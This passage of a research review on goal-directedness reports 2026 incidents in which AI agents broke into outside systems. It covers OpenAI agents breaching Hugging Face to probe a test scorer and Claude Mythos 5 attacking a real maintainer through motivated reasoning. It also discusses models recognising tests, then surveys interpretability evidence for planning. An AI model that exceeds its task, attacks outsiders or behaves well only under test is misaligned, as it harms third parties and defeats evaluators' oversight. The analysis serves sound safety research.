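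Some later work has been more systematic. Mario Giulianelli, who co-wrote *Lessons from a Chimp*, led the grid study with its matched controls. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four models for research sabotage and confirmed no instances. After four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases. It found no others as severe, according to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Only 9.2 million of those transcripts showed signs of internet access, and that smaller number is a fairer estimate of how many opportunities the models had.

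### The motive for the July break-in

Two incidents in July 2026 let investigators compare explanations for why AI systems had misbehaved without being asked to. In one, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research examine the evidence. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged, and on about 1,300 transcripts that include their written reasoning.

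METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, although the more obvious explanation is that they wanted to steal the answers to the test. Many agents had accidentally received tasks that had no solution, and they were confident that no solution existed. Within hours of making contact with one another, the agents had also found another way to produce the answers, so stolen answers would have been of little use. But they believed that the scorer would check how they had got their answers and reject them, and information about the scorer might help them get round that check.

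The check did not exist, as OpenAI's version of the test assessed only the answer. An observer who knew the real rules but not the agents' beliefs would have struggled to explain why the agents did not simply submit it. As with the wasp, the goal explains the behaviour only if we also attribute a false belief. Here the agents had written that belief down many times, so the investigators did not have to invent it to fit the behaviour.

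Another hypothesis, that each agent cared only about its own score, fits less well because some agents ran experiments that risked ruining their own tasks to gather information for the others. But the organisers of these experiments often recruited agents that had little left to lose, so this objection isn't decisive. METR found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought the research would be widely useful and were generally inclined to help their peers.

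Of 533 agents that were already in contact when the attack began, more than 90 percent joined it. This is not the rate for agents in general, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands and METR studied only the roughly 1,200 that had joined the message board.

METR also relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and it described those agents as often unreliable. It could not run new experiments on the main model. One useful experiment would be to tell the agents being studied, at the start, that only the answer counts. If METR is right about the motive, agents that already have the answer should then leave the scorer alone.

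In its report, OpenAI described persistence as valuable but said it can amplify misalignment. Everitt and colleagues' measure would give a persistent agent a high score because the agent keeps applying its abilities to the task. They note that many ethical principles require an agent to be only partly goal-directed, so that it does not use every available means to reach its goal.

### Replaying an incident with the facts changed

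The other incident occurred during UK AISI's own testing. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve data from a simulated network, but it had access to the real internet and tried to attack a software project whose maintainer was not involved in the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. The model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

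Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. This may have been an honest mistake. That is a natural explanation of the four earlier Claude incidents, in which the instructions wrongly said that the model was in a simulation with no internet access. Mythos 5 may instead have reasoned towards whatever conclusion would let it finish the task, which *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) calls "motivated reasoning". It is also possible that its conclusions about the maintainer had little effect on what it did.

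These explanations predict different results when the evidence changes. During long tasks, the model works from a summary of what it has done so far. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before the attack and added as many as 16 details indicating that the maintainer was a real person and the internet was real. They either let the model continue, with another program simulating the responses to its actions, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

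Once about four details had been added, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. If it had attacked only because of an honest mistake, the attacks should have become rarer at the same point. They did not, and even with all 16 details it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs. This suggests that the model was reading the summary but not using what it implied about harm.

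Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also often attacked in situations where their answers indicated that an attack would do harm. The result depends partly on the question, because when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, including Mythos 5, showed a clear gap between answers and behaviour.

The case for motivated reasoning comes from the model's mistakes. For example, the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and Mythos 5 often inferred from it that the maintainer was an AI agent. A human programmer who used such an assistant would have the same file, so it is almost no evidence that the maintainer was an AI. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used these arguments more often than less capable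 Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability does not explain them.

One-sided mistakes could also come from a strong prior. Most things a model meets in a security exercise are staged, and a model that had learned this would tend to read ambiguous evidence as a sign of staging. But as the task went on, Mythos 5 became more likely to say that the maintainer was simulated, without evidence to justify the change, which a fixed prior does not predict. A better test would be an exercise in which the model may act only if the target is real. If its reasoning is motivated, it should then tend to mistake simulated targets for real ones, which a strong prior would not lead it to do.

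Motivated reasoning doesn't explain everything either. Models considered harm to real people in 11 to 57 percent of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model. In the rest, they may never have raised the issue, rather than justifying the attack to themselves. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, but they had no information about the training and call their evidence indirect.

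### When a model recognises the test

To find out whether the incident was a fluke, Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated security exercises. They recorded how often each model carried an attack on an outsider to its last stage, and what reason it usually gave when it held back. They also searched each model's reasoning for statements that the responses it received were fabricated, which they were.

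| Model | Reached the last stage | Main reason for holding back | Stated that responses were fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
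| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but for different stated reasons. GPT-5.5's main stated reason for holding back was that the attack would fail, so its score may reflect a lack of skill, and a more capable model with the same inclinations might attack. Everitt and colleagues wanted to remove this confusion between skill and inclination from measures of goal-directedness.

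If a model recognises that it is being tested, the results can overstate or understate the danger. The model may attack because it realises that its target is fictional and no one will get hurt. This possibility makes GPT-6 Astra's 32 percent hard to interpret, although its instructions ruled out the attacks even within the simulation. A model may also behave well because it realises that researchers are testing its conduct.

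Suppose a new model attacks in 1 percent of test runs. Its developers may have fixed the problem, so that it attacks 1 percent of the time everywhere. Or it may detect the test in 98 percent of runs and never attack in those, but still attack 60 percent of the time when it detects no test. Its expected attack rate in the test is then 0.02 × 60, or 1.2 percent. The two models would have nearly the same test results, though in real use one would attack about 60 times as often as the other. Running the same test thousands of times would not help much.

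Anthropic's newer models attacked much less than Mythos 5, but they also suspected far more often that they were in an alignment test. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether better training or test awareness explains the improvement.

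We should expect good behaviour in a recognised test from a model that avoids harm everywhere, from a schemer hiding its goal, and from a model that has merely learned to be careful when a situation looks like a test. Looking only at runs in which a model doesn't mention being tested may not solve this problem, because the model may suspect a test without saying so. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in 2 percent of runs, but when researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45 percent of the time. It may have suspected this during the runs, or the question may have prompted the idea.

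Bad behaviour is more informative than good behaviour, even when the model says it is in a simulation. During the original incident, Mythos 5 said that its targets were part of the simulation, but they were real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat an attack in a simulation as important evidence of misalignment, whatever the model says.

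## Looking for search inside neural networks

Behavioural tests don't establish how a model arrives at its actions, so researchers also look inside the model. They can record every number a network calculates while producing an answer, but it is hard to work out what the numbers mean.

Researchers looking for search inside a network may find only a prediction or a plan. If a chess network's activations reveal the move it will play two turns from now, the network has stored a prediction. If that prediction also helps determine its current move, the network has a plan. It searches only if it works out several lines of play, scores them by how well they turn out and chooses the best. Only then would it be an optimizer, and its objective would be whatever the scores measure.

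### Learning from examples in the prompt

The most direct claim to have found a mesa-optimizer concerns in-context learning, language models' ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. If someone types three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, the model will usually translate it, even though its weights have not changed. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues proposed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022) that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, do this by running gradient descent on the examples while they compute an answer.

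Their argument starts from the attention layer, a transformer's main component. At each position in the text, the layer compares a list of numbers called a query with another list, called a key, from every position it has access to. It then adds up a third set of lists, called values, weighting each value by how well its key matches the query. Standard layers put the match scores through a function called softmax, which makes them positive and makes them add up to 1. Von Oswald and colleagues left out the softmax, which gives a linear attention layer.

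Suppose the prompt contains N pairs of numbers, x and y, and the task is to predict y for a new x using a rule of the form y = Wx. If gradient descent starts from W = 0 and takes one step with learning rate η to reduce the squared error, it arrives at

W = (η/N) × [sum of xᵢyᵢ]

so its prediction for the new input is

(η/N) × [sum of yᵢ × (xᵢ × x_new)]

A linear attention layer calculates exactly this if the keys are the x's, the values are the y's and the query is the new x. For example, let the pairs be 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, and let η be 0.4. One step gives W = 0.2 × (2 + 8) = 2, so the prediction for an input of 3 is 6. The attention layer gets the same prediction without storing W. It multiplies the keys 1 and 2 by the query to get 3 and 6, multiplies the values 2 and 4 by these numbers, and adds the results to get 30, which it multiplies by 0.2.

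This proves only that suitable weights exist. To see whether training would produce them, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on random problems of this kind, each with ten examples and ten input numbers per example. On 10,000 new problems, the layer's predictions almost exactly matched those of one step of gradient descent with the best learning rate.

Different algorithms can give the same predictions, so the researchers tested the match in other ways. After a simple rescaling, they could average the trained weights with the ones they had constructed, and the layer worked as well as before. The trained layer also made the same errors as gradient descent, which is better evidence than matching its correct answers because many methods can produce those. If the pairs in the example were 1 → 2 and 3 → 6, a gradient descent step with the same learning rate would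 overshoot and give W = 4. When the researchers used larger inputs than in training, the layer's errors grew just as those of gradient descent did.

A later theoretical result makes the close match less surprising. As the title of *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) indicates, a single linear attention layer can do no better than one such step. Deeper networks outperformed the same number of steps of plain gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues could match these networks only with a modified version that also transforms the inputs at every step, and for a five-layer network they had to tune ten extra parameters. The match was worse with softmax.

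They called these networks mesa-optimizers, but the term seems too strong for a single layer. One step from a fixed starting point is just a formula, which the layer applies without calculating the error or comparing one value of W with another. Several layers come closer to a search, since each can improve on the result of the one before. Even then, the objective would be to fit the examples in the prompt, which is nearly the same as the training criterion.

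In this first experiment, training and testing used the same kind of problem, whereas language models learn by predicting the next word. For *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues therefore trained networks to predict the next item in artificial sequences. A hidden rule produced each sequence, which a network had to infer from the earlier items.

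A single linear layer again learned to take one gradient step almost exactly. The evidence was less direct for complete transformers with softmax. Probes showed that the first layer joins each item to the one before it, which creates the pairs of inputs and outputs that gradient descent needs. Probes could also read the next item more accurately from later layers, as we would expect if each layer improved the prediction. As the sequence went on, a seven-layer network's errors fell almost exactly as they would with seven steps of the proposed algorithm. This agreement is more impressive because the researchers had tuned the algorithm to predict well, not to imitate the network.

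Their account also explains an odd failure. When they gave these networks a list of separate questions and answers, the error rose before it fell, as it sometimes does in large language models. A network that joins every item to the previous one will also join each answer to the next, unrelated question, and so learn from false pairs. But calculating the best-fitting rule directly from the same pairs produced the same rise. The failure is therefore evidence that the network joins neighbouring items, but not that it runs gradient descent on them.

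### Whether real language models do it

In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) accept that some transformers can simulate gradient descent, but deny that this shows what happens in language models trained on ordinary text.

One of their objections is that the constructed weights are very different from real ones. In a model the size of LLaMA-7B, the construction would require more than 99.99 percent of the numbers in the matrices that produce queries and keys to be zero, and far fewer are. This objection is weaker than it sounds because, as von Oswald and colleagues had pointed out, only certain products of the matrices need to match the construction, and matrices with far fewer zeros can have the same product.

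Shen and colleagues' objection about order is better. Ordinary gradient descent averages over all the examples, so their order doesn't matter, but language models are sensitive to the order of examples in a prompt. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight examples of a news classification task in ten different orders. The model's output varied more across these orders than it did after fine-tuning on the same examples, even with versions of gradient descent that depend on order. This doesn't settle the question either, because a network that wrongly paired each answer with the next question would be sensitive to order even if it did run gradient descent. Each new order would create different false pairs.

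They also compared prompting and fine-tuning. The model classified 42 percent of news items correctly after fine-tuning on eight examples, and it took 512 examples to reach 69 percent. Putting a few examples in the prompt generally worked better. The two methods also favoured different words. Their ten most probable outputs overlapped less than those of two prompts with the examples in different orders.

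These results are good evidence that examples in a prompt don't act like ordinary fine-tuning. But von Oswald and colleagues had proposed that a transformer trains a much smaller model that exists only in the transformer's activations. Shen and colleagues tried to imitate this by fine-tuning one set of weights in a single layer, and they acknowledge they could not check every possible smaller model.

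Later theory has made the original claim more precise without extending it to real language models. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that a one-layer linear transformer trained to predict the next item learns to take one gradient step if the first items of the sequences meet a certain condition. It also proves that the resulting optimizer recovers the true rule only under a stronger condition. *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023) criticizes such analyses for relying on linear attention and simple regression problems. *An extension of linear self-attention for in-context learning* (2025) questions whether plain attention is suited to in-context learning in general. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes that transformers with softmax may learn to classify examples by a version of gradient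 descent.

A network may therefore be able to implement an optimizer, and match its outputs, without running it. Shen and colleagues compare this with two sorting programs that put a list in the same order by different steps. In the regression problems, a direct formula gives the best W, and gradient descent gets as close to it as we like with enough steps. We could not tell from accurate predictions alone which method had produced them.

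### Why a probe is not enough

Looking at activations instead of outputs does not automatically solve this problem. A probe might find a fact in a network's activations even if the network doesn't use it, for two reasons. First, the probe may compute the answer from a description of the input. Researchers can check for this by training the same kind of probe on the raw input, or on a copy of the network with random weights. Second, the network may contain the information as a by-product. A thermostat's cover warms up with the room, so we could read the temperature from it, but the thermostat works from its sensor, so warming only the cover would not turn off the heater.

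Interventions test whether the network uses the information. Researchers change the activations that seem to carry it and see whether the output changes. This can mislead too, since a large enough change almost anywhere will spoil a network's output. Researchers need to compare the intervention with changes of similar size in other places or in random directions. Even then, a worse output shows only that the output depended on something at that point. The most convincing intervention inserts a particular plan and makes the network carry it out.

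### Future moves in a chess network

The search program Leela Chess Zero uses a neural network to suggest which moves to explore. Its makers trained the network to predict the results of searches by an earlier version. For *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues studied the network without the search. It still has a rating above 2600 on Lichess. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not. Each puzzle had one best line, with at least a move, the opponent's reply and a second move by the player.

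A probe could predict the player's second move with 92 percent accuracy before the player had made the first. The same kind of probe reached only 15 percent on a copy of the network with random weights, so the probe alone could not account for all of the accuracy. The 92 percent applies only to puzzles that the network solves, because the researchers could not know which moves to look for in the others.

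They then tested whether the network used this information. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board that altered the network's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. They ran the network on the original board, but replaced the activations on one square with those from the altered board. Replacing them on the square where the second move would land had an average effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the right first move from 50 to 13 percent. Replacing them on the most sensitive of the other squares, excluding the altered square and the square where the first move lands, had an effect equivalent to cutting it only to about 37 percent.

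Jenner and colleagues also intervened more precisely on an attention head, one of several units that work side by side in an attention layer. This head often carries information from the landing square of the second move to that of the first. They set the single number controlling this connection to zero. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, the effect was at least as large as a drop in probability from 50 percent to 18 percent. Setting the head's other 4,095 connections to zero together had a much smaller effect.

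Other heads connect squares that a particular piece could move between. The researchers blocked information leaving the second move's landing square in the heads for the piece that made that move, such as the rook heads for a rook move. In 60 percent of puzzles, this had at least as large an effect as the one just described. Blocking the same information in the heads for other pieces, or blocking information from a random square, had little effect. The network's choice of first move therefore seems to depend on what the piece could do after the second.

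This is good evidence of a plan, at least in difficult positions with one best line. But all these interventions made the right first move less likely. None substituted a different second move to test whether the network would choose a first move that prepared for it. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play, so they did not claim to have found a search.

### Whether the chess network compares moves

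Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs of the fifth and seventh moves as well as the third, counting both players' moves, though the probe was much less accurate for the seventh. The probes also detected information about the opponent's replies, but the interventions gave no conclusive evidence that the network used it.

Cruz also examined 609 puzzles in which the network was about equally likely to choose either of two good lines. When he disturbed the square of the first move in one line, the network became more likely to choose the other. Disturbing the third move's square often had the same effect. Part of this is automatic, because the probabilities of all moves must add up to 1, so a fall in one raises the others. The more important finding is that disturbing the third move's square could make the line's first move less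 likely to be chosen. This suggests that the network takes both lines into account, which is closer to a search. Cruz could not determine whether the network was planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, studied a newer Leela network. They split its activations into features, patterns that each tend to represent one thing, such as a square that an enemy rook defends. For each position, they listed the 100 features that most affected each of the network's two top-ranked moves. The two lists shared only about 7 percent of their features, so the network seems to assess its candidate moves largely in parallel.

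In one position, White could checkmate immediately by taking a pawn with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of only 29 percent and preferred a pawn capture at 36 percent. The researchers copied the "defended by a rook" feature onto the square of the pawn that the queen would take. The probability of the checkmating move fell to 9 percent, as it should if a rook could recapture the queen. This intervention is more informative than one that just spoils the output, because its effect depends on what the feature means.

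A feature that detected one of White's own pawns, on the other side of the board from the target, was lowering the network's probability of checkmate. When Lin and colleagues suppressed that feature, the probability rose to 91 percent. A program that searched even one move ahead and checked for mate would not have been affected by that pawn. Assessing moves in parallel and then choosing one resembles search in outline, but the assessments here were unreliable in a way that suggests heuristics.

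Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found a more systematic gap between what the chess network computes and what it plays. They used the network studied by Jenner and colleagues and read off the move it would choose if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. In many puzzles, the right move ranked first in a middle layer but not in the final one. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, nearly half of which end in checkmate.

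In the forgotten puzzles, the look-ahead worked much as it did in the puzzles the network solved. Probes could still find the later move with up to 79 percent accuracy, and cutting the connection in the attention head still made the right first move less likely. But most of the right moves were sacrifices, and the network usually replaced them with quiet moves. The last layers put more weight on king safety and on limiting the opponent's threats. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activations to reduce the weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 72 percent of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same adjustment raised its success rate from 88.6 to 92.4 percent. The network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved.

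Leela's training would not have favored the quiet moves. When the researchers ran the search that produces its training data on the forgotten puzzles, the search put an average of 93 percent of its weight on the right move. These positions had probably never occurred in training, and a preference for safe play that usually helps had carried over to positions where it does harm.

The result also makes it harder to say what the network's objective is. The network can also estimate who will win from a given position. In 97 percent of the forgotten puzzles, it rated the position after the right move above the position after the move it chose, so ordinary code that compared these ratings would usually have picked the right move. The network has an evaluation but does not reliably choose the move it rates highest. We could say that its objective combines winning with safety, or that it has a useful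 form of look-ahead and a habit of safe play that sometimes overrides it. The second description seems better, since safe play brings no benefit when checkmate is available.

### Plans in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one careless push can leave a box stuck in a corner and make the level impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that had learned the game from rewards, with no built-in planning module or model of the game's rules. The network had three layers and ran its calculation three times before each move, keeping a memory from one run to the next.

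The researchers trained probes to predict, for every square on the board, whether the network would push a box off that square and, if so, in which direction. Other probes predicted the player's steps. Each probe used only the 32 numbers in one layer that corresponded to the square, so the probe itself could do little to compute a route. Probes given the same part of the actual board did far worse.

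When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Some routes grew forward from a box, others grew backward from a target, and several grew at the same time. In one level, the network began with a short route that would not work and replaced it with a longer one. In another, it switched a box's route from one target to a different one.

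Bush and colleagues also made the network stand still for five moves at the start of 1,000 games, which gave it 15 extra rounds of calculation. Over those rounds, the arrows predicted its later actions more and more accurately. Extra time also helps networks of this type solve more levels, a result Bush and colleagues credit partly to work by Taufeeque and colleagues in 2024. In Bush and colleagues' network, this benefit appeared during training at about the time the probes began to find clear plans. A network that simply reacted to the board would gain little from the extra time.

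To test whether the plans controlled behaviour, the researchers designed levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a longer one. They changed the network's activations so that the squares on the short route were marked "never" and the start of the long route was marked with an arrow pointing along it. They did this on 200 levels where the routes were for the player to walk and 200 where they were for pushing a box. The table gives the percentage of levels that the network then solved by the long route. The ranges cover the three layers in which the researchers made the change.

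| Route changed | Using directions from the trained probes | Using random directions of similar size |
|---|---|---|
| Player's route | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| Box's route | 56–81% | 4–32% |

The researchers wrote in part of a particular route, and the network completed it and solved the level that way. In the examples they show, the arrows on the rest of the board changed to fit the new route. This is stronger evidence of a plan than the experiments on Leela provide.

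Bush and colleagues say that the process closely resembles a search from both ends at once. The network plans routes that it later drops, so something in it must distinguish good routes from bad ones. But they infer this evaluation from watching plans change, and did not find a score that ranks routes. A network that extended every route and erased those that ran into trouble would show similar changes. This could still count as a simple search, but it would be hard to say where the network represented its objective.

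The plans lead to the targets, as one would expect from the rewards. But as with the maze of red doors, they do not show exactly what the network aims for. In ordinary levels, a network that aimed to put each box on a target would make much the same plans as one that aimed to finish the level quickly.

### Choosing a rhyme in advance

A language model writes one word at a time, but a good rhyming couplet requires some preparation. If the first line ends in "night", the second has to end in a word like "light" and still make sense. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that their model Claude 3.5 Haiku picks possible rhyme words before it starts the second line.

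*What's the plan?* (2026) looked for the same thing in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. It divides planning into two parts. The model must represent the coming rhyme at the end of the first line, and that representation must then affect the words leading up to the rhyme. The researchers changed activations, watched what the models wrote, and found evidence of both parts. Their results were similar to Anthropic's.

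The words in between matter because a model could store a rhyme without preparing for it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) strengthened the features for a different rhyme and measured how soon the second line departed from the original. For comparison, the researchers had the models choose words with some randomness, which also changes a line. The intervention changed the words before the rhyme more than randomness did in models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but not in models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion.

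In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) give the clearest warning against relying on probes. They tested three families of models at more than ten sizes. In all three families, a probe could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the end of the first line, and more easily in larger models. They then replaced those activations with ones from another couplet. Only the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 relied on the information there. The other models kept using the last word of the first line, so replacing the activations had almost no effect. In the large Gemma model, five attention heads accounted for about 90 percent of the transfer of rhyme information to the end of the line.

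*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) also failed to reproduce Anthropic's result in small models, the largest of which seems to have had about 2.6 billion parameters. In 8,640 lines of verse, changing the activations at the line break did not change the rhyme. The intervention was strong enough to determine the next word almost completely, but its effect had disappeared six words later. A plan would have to last until the end of the line. These models seem to choose the rhyme only when they reach it. The paper notes that Anthropic's model is probably hundreds of times larger, so planning may appear only above a certain size.

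These results are hard to reconcile with the evidence of planning in models as small as 1 billion parameters. The type of intervention may explain some of the difference. Adding a strong signal for a rhyme shows that a model can use such a signal. Swapping in activations from another couplet shows whether the model uses the signal it normally produces. A small model might pass the first test and fail the second, much as a transformer can be capable of gradient descent without performing it.

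*Planning or Improvisation?* adds a caution about locating plans by intervention. The researchers found a single position where changing a rhyme feature had an unusually strong effect. Their other changes were also most effective there, and only the size of the effect depended on the feature. A strong effect at one position therefore doesn't by itself show that the model stores its plan there.

The larger models probably plan, in that a word they have not yet written affects the words before it. This planning would count as search if a model also compared several rhymes by how good a line each allowed, but representing more than one candidate is not enough to show that it does. The planning is also little evidence of the model's objective, since a model would prepare its rhymes whether it aimed to write a good poem or only predicted how a couplet is likely to continue.
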